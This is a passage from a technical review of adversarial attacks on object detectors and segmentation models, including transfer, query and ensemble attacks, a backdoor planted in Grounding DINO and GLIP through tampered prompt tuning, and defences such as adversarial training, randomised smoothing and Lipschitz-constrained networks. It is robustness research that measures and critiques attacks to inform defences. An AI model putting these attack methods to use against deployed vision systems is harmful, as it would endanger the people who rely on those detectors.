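| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 4.73 |
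| DINO, InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 5.75 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 4.12 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 11.56 |

Both attacks ruin every detector, including EVA, which has over a billion parameters. The attention attack clearly beats AFOG on DETR. On DINO it leads by at most 3.2 points, and AFOG is very slightly ahead with ConvNeXt. Small gaps may reflect different code, because Jayasundara and colleagues took AFOG's scores from its own paper instead of rerunning it. The lead on DETR is less likely to be an accident, since the attention attack did more damage with a quarter of the budget than AFOG did with the full budget.

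Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that attention itself is the weakness, because four very different corruptions all work. But the perturbation can change attention only by changing the backbone's features, and damaged features could ruin the detections whatever happens to the attention. TransRPN, which only makes features differ from their clean values, defeated detectors that have no attention.

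The results for DINO also suggest that the damage comes from changes to the features. Each DINO token already reads only a few selected points, and the attack tries to even out the weights on those points without targeting their positions. It cut mAP from 56.8% to 4.73%, a large drop for what seems like a mild change. Jayasundara and colleagues don't report a control that attacks the features entering the same layer with the same budget, which would be a useful comparison.

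### Is DETR harder to attack than its successors?

DETR looks comparatively robust when the attacker can change only a few pixels. Zhang and colleagues compared nine detectors by perturbing the outlines of 1,000 people in COCO images, changing at most 5% of each person's area. The table shows how often some of the detectors still found the person. The "refined" attack also adjusts which pixels to change when the plain outline fails.

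| Detector | Clean | Square patch | Outline | Refined outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 92.1% | 11.5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 98.3% | 85.0% | 9.7% | 2.0% |
| DETR | 99.6% | 94.5% | 25.3% | 5.2% |
| DAB-DETR | 98.5% | 74.7% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Deformable DETR | 97.3% | 67.1% | 2.6% | 0.3% |

DETR resisted the outline attack best of the nine detectors, and its two later versions were much easier to fool. Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons. The later versions train with focal loss, which gives more weight to hard-to-classify examples. They also gather information from a smaller part of the image, so a local change has more influence. The test can't separate these explanations because both later versions have both changes.

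This advantage disappears when the attacker can change every pixel slightly. AFOG cut the scores of DETR and DINO, both with ResNet-50 backbones, to about a tenth of their clean values, and the attention attack hurt DETR more. Drawing on the whole image may help DETR when most of the image is clean, but it can't help much when the perturbation is everywhere.

### Matching a box to a phrase

Detectors such as GLIP and Grounding DINO have no fixed list of classes and instead look for whatever the user describes in a text prompt. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) explains that Grounding DINO encodes the image and the text separately, uses the text to choose which parts of the image to examine, and then refines its predictions using attention over both. Its classification loss compares each predicted object with the words of the prompt.

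In simplified form, the score for prediction $i$ and word $j$ is the dot product $q_i \cdot t_j$ of an image vector and a text vector. It plays the same role as a logit, so the white-box attacks also apply in principle. An attacker can hide an object by lowering its scores for every word in the prompt, or make the detector mislabel it by raising the score of a wrong word above that of the right one.

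The attack is difficult because the user chooses the words. Suppose the text vectors are (1, −1) for "dog", (−1, 1) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "animal", and the detector reports any score above zero. A prediction with the image vector (2, 1) scores 1 for "dog", −1 for "cat" and 3 for "animal". If an attack changes the image vector to (1, 2), the detector labels the dog as a cat, but the score for "animal" is still 3, so a user who searches for animals would notice nothing wrong.

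In Grounding DINO, the image vector also depends on the prompt because the model mixes text and image features at several stages. A perturbation made with one prompt may therefore fail with another, even if both contain the word "dog". Training the perturbation on several phrases per image, which helped the universal attack on SAM3, might reduce this problem.

*Grounding DINO* (2023) acknowledges that the model is open to adversarial attacks. The backdoor in the 2025 paper, one published attack that interferes with the match between image and phrase, also works on GLIP. The attacker must tamper with the model during prompt tuning, which adapts a model through small learned additions to its inputs. The victim must then use the tampered model, so the attack gives little indication of how large a perturbation would break the match in an untampered model.

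## Do the attacks work on models whose internals are hidden?

A black-box attacker can build the attack on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the victim, or can query the victim directly. Transfer requires no prior contact with the victim, but the attacker gets no feedback while building the attack. Queries provide that feedback, but estimating a gradient from them is slow. One backward pass through a white-box model computes the gradient for all 750,000 values of a 500×500 colour image, while an attacker who sees only scores would need about 750,000 queries to estimate the same gradient one value at a time.

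Early transfer attacks were weak. DAG's perturbations had little effect when both the backbone and the architecture changed, and even R-AP's summed perturbations left R-FCN with 78% of its score. Later attacks target what different detectors share.

### Shared features and shared relevance

*Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* introduced UEA, the perturbation generator that runs almost 1,000 times faster than DAG. The generator is a network that takes a clean image and outputs an attacked one. Its training loss combines DAG's logit loss, a penalty on the size of the change, and a term from a second network that tries to tell attacked images from clean ones. It also includes a feature loss,

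$$\sum_m \big\| A_m \odot (X_m - R_m) \big\|_2,$$

where $X_m$ is the surrogate's feature map at layer $m$ and $R_m$ is a random feature map that stays fixed during training. Minimising this loss replaces the image's real features with meaningless ones. The weights $A_m$ are larger where high-scoring region proposals overlap, so the damage falls mostly on objects.

On PASCAL VOC, DAG and UEA both cut the mAP of the surrogate, a Faster R-CNN, from 70% to 5%. On SSD300, which wasn't used to make the perturbations, DAG lowered mAP only from 68% to 64%, while UEA lowered it to 20%. UEA's generator, when trained without its feature loss, had little effect on SSD300, which fits TransRPN's later finding that feature losses transfer best. But both detectors use a VGG-16 backbone, so the test doesn't show that UEA works across backbones. UEA has no $L_\infty$ limit, so its perturbations and DAG's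 may have differed in size.

In *Relevance Attack on Detectors*, Chen, He and colleagues (2020) looked for something detectors share even when their backbones differ. They chose the relevance map, which shows how much each pixel contributed to an output. Interpretability software computes the map by passing relevance backwards through the network. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and two units in the layer below contributed to it in a 3 to 1 ratio, those two units receive 6 and 2. Chen and colleagues saw that different detectors produce similar maps for the same photograph.

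The RAD attack computes one map for the class scores of 20 high-confidence boxes and perturbs the image to suppress that map. At each step, RAD averages the gradient over several copies of the image, each half as bright as the one before. This averaging comes from attacks on classifiers and makes the perturbation depend less on details of the surrogate.

The table shows mAP on 5,000 COCO images. The attacks use YOLOv3 as the surrogate, a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale and ten steps. The noise has a standard deviation of 9, which is somewhat larger than the typical change RAD makes.

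| Victim | Clean | Noise | DAG | RAD, no darker copies | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD512 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 20.8 | 18.1 | 14.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.7 | 31.6 | 23.4 | 20.5 | 17.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | 42.1 | 35.0 | 26.8 | 24.3 | 20.4 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | 46.9 | 38.8 | 31.0 | 28.2 | 23.8 |
| EfficientDet | 53.9 | 48.6 | 40.6 | 39.9 | 35.0 |

RAD transfers better than DAG to every victim model. Under RAD, EfficientDet kept 65% of its mAP and Hybrid Task Cascade kept slightly more than half, so Chen and colleagues overstate the result when they say that RAD more than halves the mAP of all eight black-box detectors.

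The relevance map also accounts for less of RAD's lead than the darker copies do. On Faster R-CNN, RAD beats DAG by 6.4 points, 3.5 of which come from the copies. On EfficientDet, the copies contribute 4.9 points of RAD's 5.6-point lead. DAG could probably use the same technique.

### Changing the neighbours' labels too

An attack that tries to make a detector report a car as a boat may fail if the detector uses context, because a boat is unlikely to appear between a bus and a traffic light. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduces an attack that also changes the labels of some surrounding objects.

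The attacker first builds a graph with object classes as nodes. Its edges record how often two classes appear together, their usual distance apart and their relative sizes. The attacker uses this graph to choose false labels for "helper" objects that make the intended label more plausible. In the example, the bus might also become a boat. The attack then adds perturbations for the car and its helpers one after another. Cai and colleagues report that these plans transfer significantly better to black-box detectors than changing the victim object alone.

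A follow-up, *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022), also considers a system that checks whether the detected objects belong together. The attacker estimates in advance which label changes are likely to succeed, chooses a plan that produces a normal combination of objects, and sends a single image. The attack counts as successful only if the victim object gets the intended label and the check finds no inconsistency, which is a much harder test than lowering mAP.

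### Searching over surrogates instead of pixels

An attacker who can make a few queries may use them to find out which surrogates resemble the victim. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes how to do this. The attacker minimises a weighted sum of the losses of $M$ surrogates,

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m\, L_m(x+\delta), \qquad \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m = 1,$$

where $L_m$ is small when surrogate $m$ gives the output the attacker wants. For any set of weights $\alpha$, a fixed number of PGD steps produces a perturbation. The attacker sends the resulting image to the victim, changes the weights according to the answer, and tries again. With two surrogates there is only one number to search for, because the weights add up to 1. A search over the pixels of a 500×500 image would involve 750,000.

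Cai, Tan and Asif extended this idea to detectors and segmentation models in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (2023). Their attack, EBAD, also balances the surrogates before it queries the victim. Balancing matters because detectors compute their losses differently. If one surrogate's gradient is typically 20 times larger than another's, equal weights would produce a perturbation that hardly affects the second model. They report that both the balancing and the search are critical to success, and that one image can fool black-box models for several tasks at once. They acknowledge that EBAD needs more memory and computation than a single-surrogate attack, and that it may not work well without a varied set of surrogates.

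### Learning from the victim's answers

Some attacks use queries to choose the pixel changes themselves. In a simple random search, the attacker changes a small rectangle of the image, sends the image to the victim model and keeps the change only if it helps. For example, the attacker undoes a change that raises the model's confidence in a dog from 0.90 to 0.93, then keeps the next change because it lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.84, and continues from there.

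PRFA (parallel rectangle flip attack), a 2021 attack by Liang, Wu and colleagues, makes this search more efficient by changing several rectangles at once and concentrating on areas with objects. It looks for changes that reduce both the detector's confidence and the overlap between the predicted and true boxes.

GARSDC, a later query attack, uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a set of candidate perturbations, combines the best ones and changes them at random. It favors candidates that cause false boxes as well as missed objects. It starts from perturbations made on surrogates, so it combines transfer with queries.

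Such searches can take many queries. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier query attack that needed more than 30,000, and Nguyen and colleagues found that several papers allowed between 5,000 and 100,000. Nguyen and colleagues consider so many queries impractical because the attacked model's owner could easily notice them. At 30 images per second, 30,000 queries take about 17 minutes, so the main obstacle is probably detection or a query limit rather than time.

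Query counts from different papers are hard to compare. Nguyen and colleagues use "query" for white-box gradient steps, which reveal far more than a list of boxes, so their figure of 50 to 100 queries for DAG and R-AP doesn't indicate how many a black-box attack would need. The criteria for success differ too. They classify PRFA as untargeted, so any wrong output counts as success, while EBAD aims to produce a chosen label. A targeted attack that needs 1,000 queries could therefore be more efficient than an untargeted one that needs 500.

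### Seven detectors attacked through one another

Nguyen and colleagues ran the broadest transfer tests of detectors covered here, using EBAD with a perturbation budget of 10/255 and at most ten queries. They first used each of seven detectors as the surrogate for attacks on all seven, giving 49 pairs. Seven are white-box, because the surrogate and the victim are the same model, and the other 42 are black-box.

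The table shows the percentage drop in each victim's mAP. The noise results come from a separate test with the same budget, on 5,000 COCO images instead of 500. For GLIP, the noise results cover four versions with the same type of backbone.

| Victim | Itself as surrogate | Mean of six other surrogates | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 17.4 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 22.8 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
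| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 43.4 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 27.4 | 11.1 | 5.8 |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| GLIP, Swin-T | 14.9 | 4.6 | 3.3–4.1 |

The mean black-box drops ranged from 4.4% to 11.1%, and for every victim except GLIP they were between 1.4 and 1.9 times the drop from random noise. The largest drop for any black-box pair was 19.1%, for RetinaNet with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate. Both detectors use a ResNet-50 backbone, but a shared backbone didn't guarantee a large drop. FCOS and DETR also use ResNet-50, and neither lost more than 10% with any other model as the surrogate.

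### More surrogates and newer victims

In a second test, Nguyen and colleagues used groups of surrogate models to make attacked images. They tuned the surrogate weights on RetinaNet, then tested the images on other detectors without further queries. The survey mentions 26 unseen detectors, but its table lists only 23 in total, and a few of those were used to make the images.

The smaller group contained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and the larger group added SSD and FCOS. The table shows the percentage drops for some of the unseen victim models.

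| Victim | Noise | Two surrogates | Four surrogates | Four surrogates, small objects | Four surrogates, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.3 | 15.1 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 20.9 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 2.4 | 7.0 | 9.5 | 15.1 | 8.3 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| RTMDet-M | 4.1 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 22.5 | 10.2 |
| GLIP, Swin-L | 1.9 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
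| Grounding DINO, Swin-T | 2.9 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 16.9 | 8.0 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 14.2 | 3.5 |

Attacks made with four surrogates worked better than those made with two on every unseen detector. Nguyen and colleagues credit the variety of the larger group, which is plausible because the four include one-stage, two-stage and anchor-free designs. But the number of surrogates could also explain the result, since they didn't test four similar ones. Attacks made with YOLOv3 and GLIP did less damage than those made with the four older detectors, even to RTMDet and Grounding DINO.

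Small objects, those covering less than 32×32 pixels, lost a larger share of their score than large ones. This may partly be because detectors usually score lower on small objects, which makes the same drop in points a larger share of the score. A fall from 20% to 15% is a relative drop of 25%, while a fall from 50% to 45% is a relative drop of 10%. Small objects may also be more sensitive to any disturbance, but the survey doesn't break down the noise results by size.

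### Are the newer detectors robust?

With two surrogates, every version of RTMDet, GLIP and Grounding DINO lost less than 10% of its mAP. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that newer detectors may be more robust, perhaps because of their architecture and larger training sets. With four surrogates, some drops exceeded 10%, reaching 13.6% for one version of GLIP, but they were still smaller than for most older detectors.

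The results for DETR make this inference doubtful. When DETR was its own surrogate, EBAD lowered its mAP by only 8.01%, less than the drop caused by perturbations made on RetinaNet and about a third of the 25.5% drop caused by the four other surrogates. An effective white-box attack should do much better than a transferred one, because it can follow the victim's gradient. Other white-box attacks left DETR with less than 1% mAP at a smaller budget of 8/255. So the small drop in this test came from EBAD being a weak attack on DETR, not from DETR being robust.

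EBAD was also weak against the older detectors. On Faster R-CNN, it lowered mAP by 22.4% in ten steps, while TOG's untargeted attack lowered it by 55.6% with the same budget and number of steps. EBAD lowered mAP slightly more after one step (24.3%) than after ten. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average change to a pixel started near the limit of 10 and shrank to about 5 during the attack. EBAD was designed to change labels, which may explain why further steps didn't lower mAP.

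A small black-box drop is also a poor measure of how vulnerable a detector is. YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone had the smallest mean black-box drop of the seven detectors and by far the largest white-box drop. It is an old model, yet with four surrogates it lost less than RTMDet-M did. Its black-box drop may be small because its features differ from those of the surrogates, and the same could be true of Grounding DINO.

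Newer detectors seem to resist random noise somewhat better, and an attacker limited to these surrogates would have had trouble attacking them. But testing whether they are robust would require strong white-box attacks on each one and transfer attacks from surrogates with similar backbones.

### Why segmentation transfer is difficult

In *SegTrans*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why perturbations often fail to transfer between segmentation models. First, the victim model can use context, so it may still recognise a motorcycle from its rider after an attack damages the motorcycle's features. In their tests, attacks worked better after they removed the background from the images, which supports this explanation. Second, the perturbation depends too much on the surrogate's features. Heatmaps show that different regions of the same photograph influence different segmentation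 models.

This seems to conflict with RAD, which relies on different detectors having similar relevance maps. Both papers support their claims with example images and compute the maps differently, so the examples don't settle how similar the models are.

SegTrans deals with both problems by hiding most of the image during the attack. It divides the image into 16 cells, keeps a random 32×32-pixel square in each cell and sets everything else to black. On a 500×500 image, about 6.6% of the pixels would remain. At each step, it makes five such copies with masks $\mathbf{m}_j$ and raises

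$$\sum_{j=1}^{5} J\big(f((x+\delta)\odot \mathbf{m}_j),\, y\big),$$

where $f$ is the surrogate and $J$ the ordinary segmentation loss. The surrogate can't use the rider to recognise the motorcycle if the rider is hidden. And since the visible squares change at every step, the perturbation can't rely on one particular arrangement of features.

The table shows results for attacks on DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone, using surrogates with ResNet-50 backbones. All the attacks have a budget of 8/255. The figures are percentage points of mIoU lost, which the paper calls the "attack success rate". Clean scores were 75.6% on PASCAL VOC and 64.1% on Cityscapes. MI-FGSM is a classifier attack that carries part of each gradient over to the next step.

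| Attack | VOC, FCN surrogate | VOC, PSPNet surrogate | Cityscapes, FCN surrogate | Cityscapes, PSPNet surrogate | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 37.9 | 39.0 | 44.4 | 38.5 | 38 |
| CosPGD | 39.2 | 41.6 | 47.6 | 44.4 | 38 |
| MI-FGSM | 51.1 | 49.7 | 50.5 | 48.4 | 32 |
| EBAD | 49.9 | 48.2 | 53.9 | 51.5 | 38 |
| SegTrans | 62.6 | 58.1 | 60.6 | 54.4 | 31 |

SegTrans beat EBAD by an average of 8.55 points across the paper's twelve comparisons, but its images are noisier, as the last column shows. SegTrans used nearly the whole budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, since a PSNR of 30.6 corresponds to a typical change of about 7.5. Most of its rivals used less than half, since a PSNR of 38 corresponds to about 3.2. SegTrans still leads MI-FGSM, whose changes are closer in size to its own, by 6 to 12 points in this table, so the masking probably does help.

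Song and colleagues say that SegTrans is at most 6% slower than PGD, but in their measurements it processed 18% fewer images per second on PASCAL VOC and 23% fewer on Cityscapes. It still processed about twice as many as EBAD. The attacked models were all older convolutional ones, so these results don't show whether SegTrans works on transformers.

The same experiments suggest that the backbone matters more than the rest of the model. A SegTrans perturbation made on an FCN with a ResNet-101 backbone lowered the DeepLabV3+'s score on PASCAL VOC by 73.6 points, to almost zero. One made on another DeepLabV3+ with a MobileNet backbone lowered it by only 25.0 points.

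### Crossing between detection and segmentation

If a shared backbone is enough, a perturbation should also transfer to a model for a different task. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) provide recent evidence in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*. They separately attacked six detectors and five instance segmentation models, all fine-tuned on the driving dataset BDD100K, using 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 16/255. They tested all eleven models on each set of 1,000 attacked images. The table shows some of the mAP scores.

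| Perturbation made on | Tested on | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 0.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 10.1 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 8.8 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-T | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 24.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | Mask2Former, Swin-T | 21.0 | 7.1 |
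| Mask2Former, Swin-T | Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 31.8 | 22.4 |

Between models with ResNet-50 backbones, perturbations transferred very well from detection to instance segmentation and somewhat less well in the other direction. Mask R-CNN is essentially Faster R-CNN with an extra output for masks, so their shared architecture could partly explain the result in the first row. But perturbations from RetinaNet, a one-stage detector with a different design, did even more damage.

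Sharing a Swin-T backbone, a type of transformer, made much less difference. Perturbations from the Swin-T Faster R-CNN left Mask2Former at 7.1%, and those from the ResNet-50 RetinaNet left it at 7.3%. Mask2Former's perturbations damaged the Swin-T Faster R-CNN less than any other model's did. Sharing a backbone therefore had a clear effect for ResNets, but these tests don't show that it does in general.

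The attack also transferred better with a larger perturbation budget. With the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, Mask R-CNN's mAP fell from 19.8% to 13.4% at 4/255, to 6.2% at 8/255 and to 1.5% at 16/255.

These results are another reason to doubt the low transfer rates in the survey. Both studies used a ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN to attack a ResNet-50 RetinaNet. RetinaNet lost 19% of its mAP in the survey and 92% in the tests by Chen, Monteuuis and Petit. Their larger perturbation budget probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Mask R-CNN still lost 69% of its score to perturbations from the same surrogate at 8/255, which is below the survey's 10/255. Their attack also took more steps and directly targeted the detection loss, and their models had all been trained on the same driving images, which may have made transfer easier.

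## How robust are defended detectors and segmentation models?

A model can look robust because the attack used to test it is weak. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2018) compared well-known segmentation networks on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes using FGSM and multi-step versions of it. These attacks raise the ordinary loss averaged over pixels, and they took only a few steps at small budgets. Matyasko and colleagues cite the paper as an example of early work that created a "mistaken belief" that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers.

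A defended model's measured robustness can depend heavily on the loss used in the attack. Matyasko and colleagues attacked a PSPNet adversarially trained on PASCAL VOC, with a budget of 1/255. Its pixel accuracy was 22.7% after 300 steps of PGD on the ordinary loss, but 2.3% after 300 steps of TsallisPGD, which uses the same optimiser with a different loss. Running only the first attack would have overestimated the model's accuracy under attack by a factor of about ten.

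### Adversarial training for detectors

Adversarial training is the most common defence. It looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right].$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. A ten-step attack adds ten forward and backward passes to every training step, so training takes about eleven times as long.

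In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Wang (2019) found that the gradients of a detector's class and box losses partly conflict, so an attack on their sum can be weaker than it should be. Their method, MTD, makes two attacked versions of each training image, one using the class loss and one using the box loss, and trains on the version with the higher total loss.

*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) retrained the one-stage detector SSD with MTD on PASCAL VOC. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an $L_2$ budget of 5 on a 300×300 image allows a typical change of about 2.5 on the 0–255 scale. At that budget, six white-box attacks lowered the ordinary SSD's mAP from 78.7% to between 0% and 1.7%. The MTD version scored 64.1% on clean images, 14.6 points below the ordinary SSD, and between 15.1% and 38.4% under attack, so the strongest attack still removed most of its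 score.

The training procedure also made a big difference. Lébé and colleagues first followed the original procedure, which uses batch normalisation, a layer that rescales features during training. That version reached only 46.6% on clean images and did worse under all six attacks than the version without it. They seem to have changed the optimiser as well, so batch normalisation may not explain the whole difference.

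RobustDet, a 2022 defence, combines adversarial training with a small extra network that estimates whether the image has been attacked. The detector then mixes several sets of filters based on that estimate. Chen and colleagues, in their paper on multi-task consistency, added RobustDet to a Faster R-CNN trained on driving images. It raised mAP under a 40-step PGD attack at 16/255 from 0.18% to 6.2%, which is still hardly usable, and lowered clean mAP from 30.2% to 19.8%. Chen and colleagues say that better training settings might improve both scores.

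Later work suggests that how the backbone is pretrained matters more than these refinements. Detectors normally start from a backbone trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Li, Chen and Hu (2025), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, argue that this pretraining should already include adversarial training. They report much better robustness than earlier methods without changing the detector's structure. This makes sense because the class and box outputs both depend on the backbone's features, and because ImageNet has over a million images, while the usual PASCAL VOC training set has about 16,000. It also fits earlier evidence from TransRPN, which defeated many kinds of detector by disturbing only the features.

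### Adversarial training for segmentation

Xu, Zhao and Jia (2021) introduced DDC-AT in *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*. The method adds branches to the network during training and divides the pixels among them according to how they respond to perturbations. The finished model doesn't include the added branches, so it runs as fast as before.

Croce and colleagues found that earlier adversarially trained segmentation models were weak or not robust at all under stronger attacks. Their method, PIR-AT, starts from a classifier adversarially trained on ImageNet, then continues adversarial training on segmentation. They report that this cuts training time by up to a factor of six.

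The table gives mIoU in percent for models trained in these ways. The attacked scores are the lowest that Matyasko and colleagues obtained with any of their six attacks, each run for 300 steps.

| Model and dataset | Training | Clean | Budgets (0–255) | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | Ordinary | 68.6 | 0.25 / 0.5 / 1 | 5.0 / 0.1 / 0.0 |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | DDC-AT | 64.7 | 0.25 / 0.5 / 1 | 32.1 / 13.9 / 1.5 |
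| UPerNet, PASCAL VOC | PIR-AT | 75.2 | 4 / 8 / 12 | 64.7 / 39.0 / 9.7 |
| UPerNet, ADE20K | PIR-AT | 31.8 | 4 / 8 / 12 | 18.9 / 7.0 / 0.8 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K | PIR-AT | 28.6 | 4 / 8 / 12 | 16.5 / 7.5 / 2.0 |

DDC-AT lowered clean mIoU on Cityscapes by about four points and protected the model only against extremely small changes. At 1/255, the model kept almost none of its mIoU. The PIR-AT model for PASCAL VOC kept 86% of its clean score at 4/255 and about half at 8/255. On ADE20K, which has many more classes, a PIR-AT model kept 59% at 4/255 and only 22% at 8/255.

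The difference between DDC-AT and PIR-AT is too large to be an accident, but some of it may come from the networks, since the PIR-AT models use newer backbones than the ResNet-50 in PSPNet. The table includes no ordinarily trained UPerNet or Segmenter, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the networks or how much PIR-AT lowers clean accuracy. In the EroSeg tests, adversarial training lowered DeepLabV3's clean mIoU by about 5 to 10 points.

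Adversarial training has no separate component for an attacker to bypass, and these attackers had full access to the trained models. Even so, the scores under attack are only upper limits on robustness, because a stronger attack could lower them further. On PASCAL VOC at 8/255, combining several runs of the Tsallis loss lowered the UPerNet's mIoU from 39.0% to 36.3%, but the SEA attack suite had already lowered it to 34.6% on what appears to be the same model.

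### Certified predictions

A certified defence replaces this kind of testing with a proof that, for a given image and budget, no perturbation within the budget can change some property of the output. The guarantee covers even attacks not yet invented, but only for that property and that type of budget.

Randomised smoothing gives such guarantees for segmentation. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) adapted it in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*. (This is a different Fischer from the one who removed pedestrians from segmentation maps.) The method runs the model on many copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and gives each pixel its most common class. If the true probability of that class under the noise is at least $p$, with $p > 0.5$, the pixel's class can't change for any perturbation with an $L_2$ length below

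$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.75$, for example, $R$ is about 0.17.

The model can only estimate $p$ from a sample, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. A full-size Cityscapes image has about two million pixels. If each certificate had a 0.1% chance of error, about 2,000 could be wrong. The method therefore corrects for the number of pixels and abstains on those where the evidence is too weak. With high probability, every pixel that it certifies keeps its class within the radius. This guarantee doesn't mean that the class is correct, and it doesn't cover the pixels where the method abstains or the original model without the noise.

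A radius of 0.17 is also very small for a whole image. Within it, an attacker could change one colour value by 43 on the 0–255 scale, or all six million values by only about 0.017 each. An $L_\infty$ budget of 1/255 allows perturbations with an $L_2$ length of up to 9.8 on the same image, about 58 times the certified radius, so this certificate doesn't cover most of the $L_\infty$ attacks described so far.

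Boxes need a different method because their coordinates are numbers, not classes. Taking the average over the noisy copies would be risky, since a few extreme values can move an average a long way. Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, use the median instead. Let $h_q(x)$ be the value below which a share $q$ of the noisy outputs fall. For any perturbation with $\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$,

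$$h_{\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)}(x) \;\le\; h_{0.5}(x+\delta) \;\le\; h_{\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)}(x).$$

If $\varepsilon$ equals $\sigma$, the two limits are the 16th and 84th percentiles. Suppose the median box is 100 pixels square, and across the noisy copies these percentiles lie 4 pixels either side of the median for each edge. No perturbation within the budget can move any edge of the median box by more than 4 pixels. In the worst case, all four edges move inwards and leave a box 92 pixels square, so the IoU with the original box is at least 0.84.

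Under an $L_2$ budget, median smoothing certifies the classes of the smoothed detector's boxes and a range for each box coordinate. As with pixel certificates in segmentation, the guarantee doesn't extend to the original detector. Detectors return a varying number of boxes in no fixed order, so the method must sort the boxes before taking medians. The certified ranges are wider when boxes from different noisy copies of the image are matched poorly.

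The main practical problem is time. Lébé and colleagues point out that Chiang and colleagues ran the detector 2,000 times for each image. YOLOv5 took 16 milliseconds per run on an A100 in the Overload tests, and at that speed 2,000 runs would take 32 seconds if done one after another.

Formal verification calculates bounds on the output directly from the network, without random noise, but so far it works only on small problems. *VerifIoU* (2025) bounds the worst possible IoU for detectors that find a single object. *Towards Certified Object Detectors* (2025) certifies a modified YOLOv2 that finds runways in 128×128-pixel crops, under an $L_\infty$ budget. Lébé and colleagues conclude that neither approach is ready for large detectors and datasets.

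### Limiting how fast the outputs can change

LipSSD, the detector that Lébé and colleagues designed, limits how strongly its class scores can react to a change in the image. A network $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of $L$ if

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

for every image and perturbation. When layers follow one another, their constants multiply to give an upper limit for the whole network. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 could in principle enlarge a perturbation about a million times, while twenty layers with a constant of 1 can't enlarge it at all.

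For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the Lipschitz constant is the matrix's largest singular value, the most it can stretch any input. LipSSD keeps all singular values close to 1, because small ones would weaken the training signal from layer to layer. It also replaces ReLU, the usual function that sets negative values to zero, with a function that sorts values in small groups. Lébé and colleagues left one pooling layer with overlapping windows unchanged, and it has a constant of 3.

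Limiting a classifier's Lipschitz constant makes it possible to certify its robustness. If the constant is 1 and the highest logit leads every other by $m$, no perturbation shorter than $m/\sqrt{2}$ can change the predicted class. LipSSD provides no such certificate because the part that predicts box positions has no limit on its Lipschitz constant, and a certificate would also have to account for confidence thresholds and non-maximum suppression. Lébé and colleagues acknowledge this and present LipSSD as an empirical defence.

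They control the balance between accuracy and robustness through a temperature $\tau$ in the classification loss:

$$L_\tau = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\tau g(x),\, y\big),$$

where CE is cross-entropy. With two classes and $\tau = 1$, a lead of 2.2 between the logits gives a probability of 0.9. With $\tau = 0.1$, the lead has to be 22. A low temperature therefore pushes the model towards larger leads, which are harder for an attacker to overcome, but it also lowers clean accuracy.

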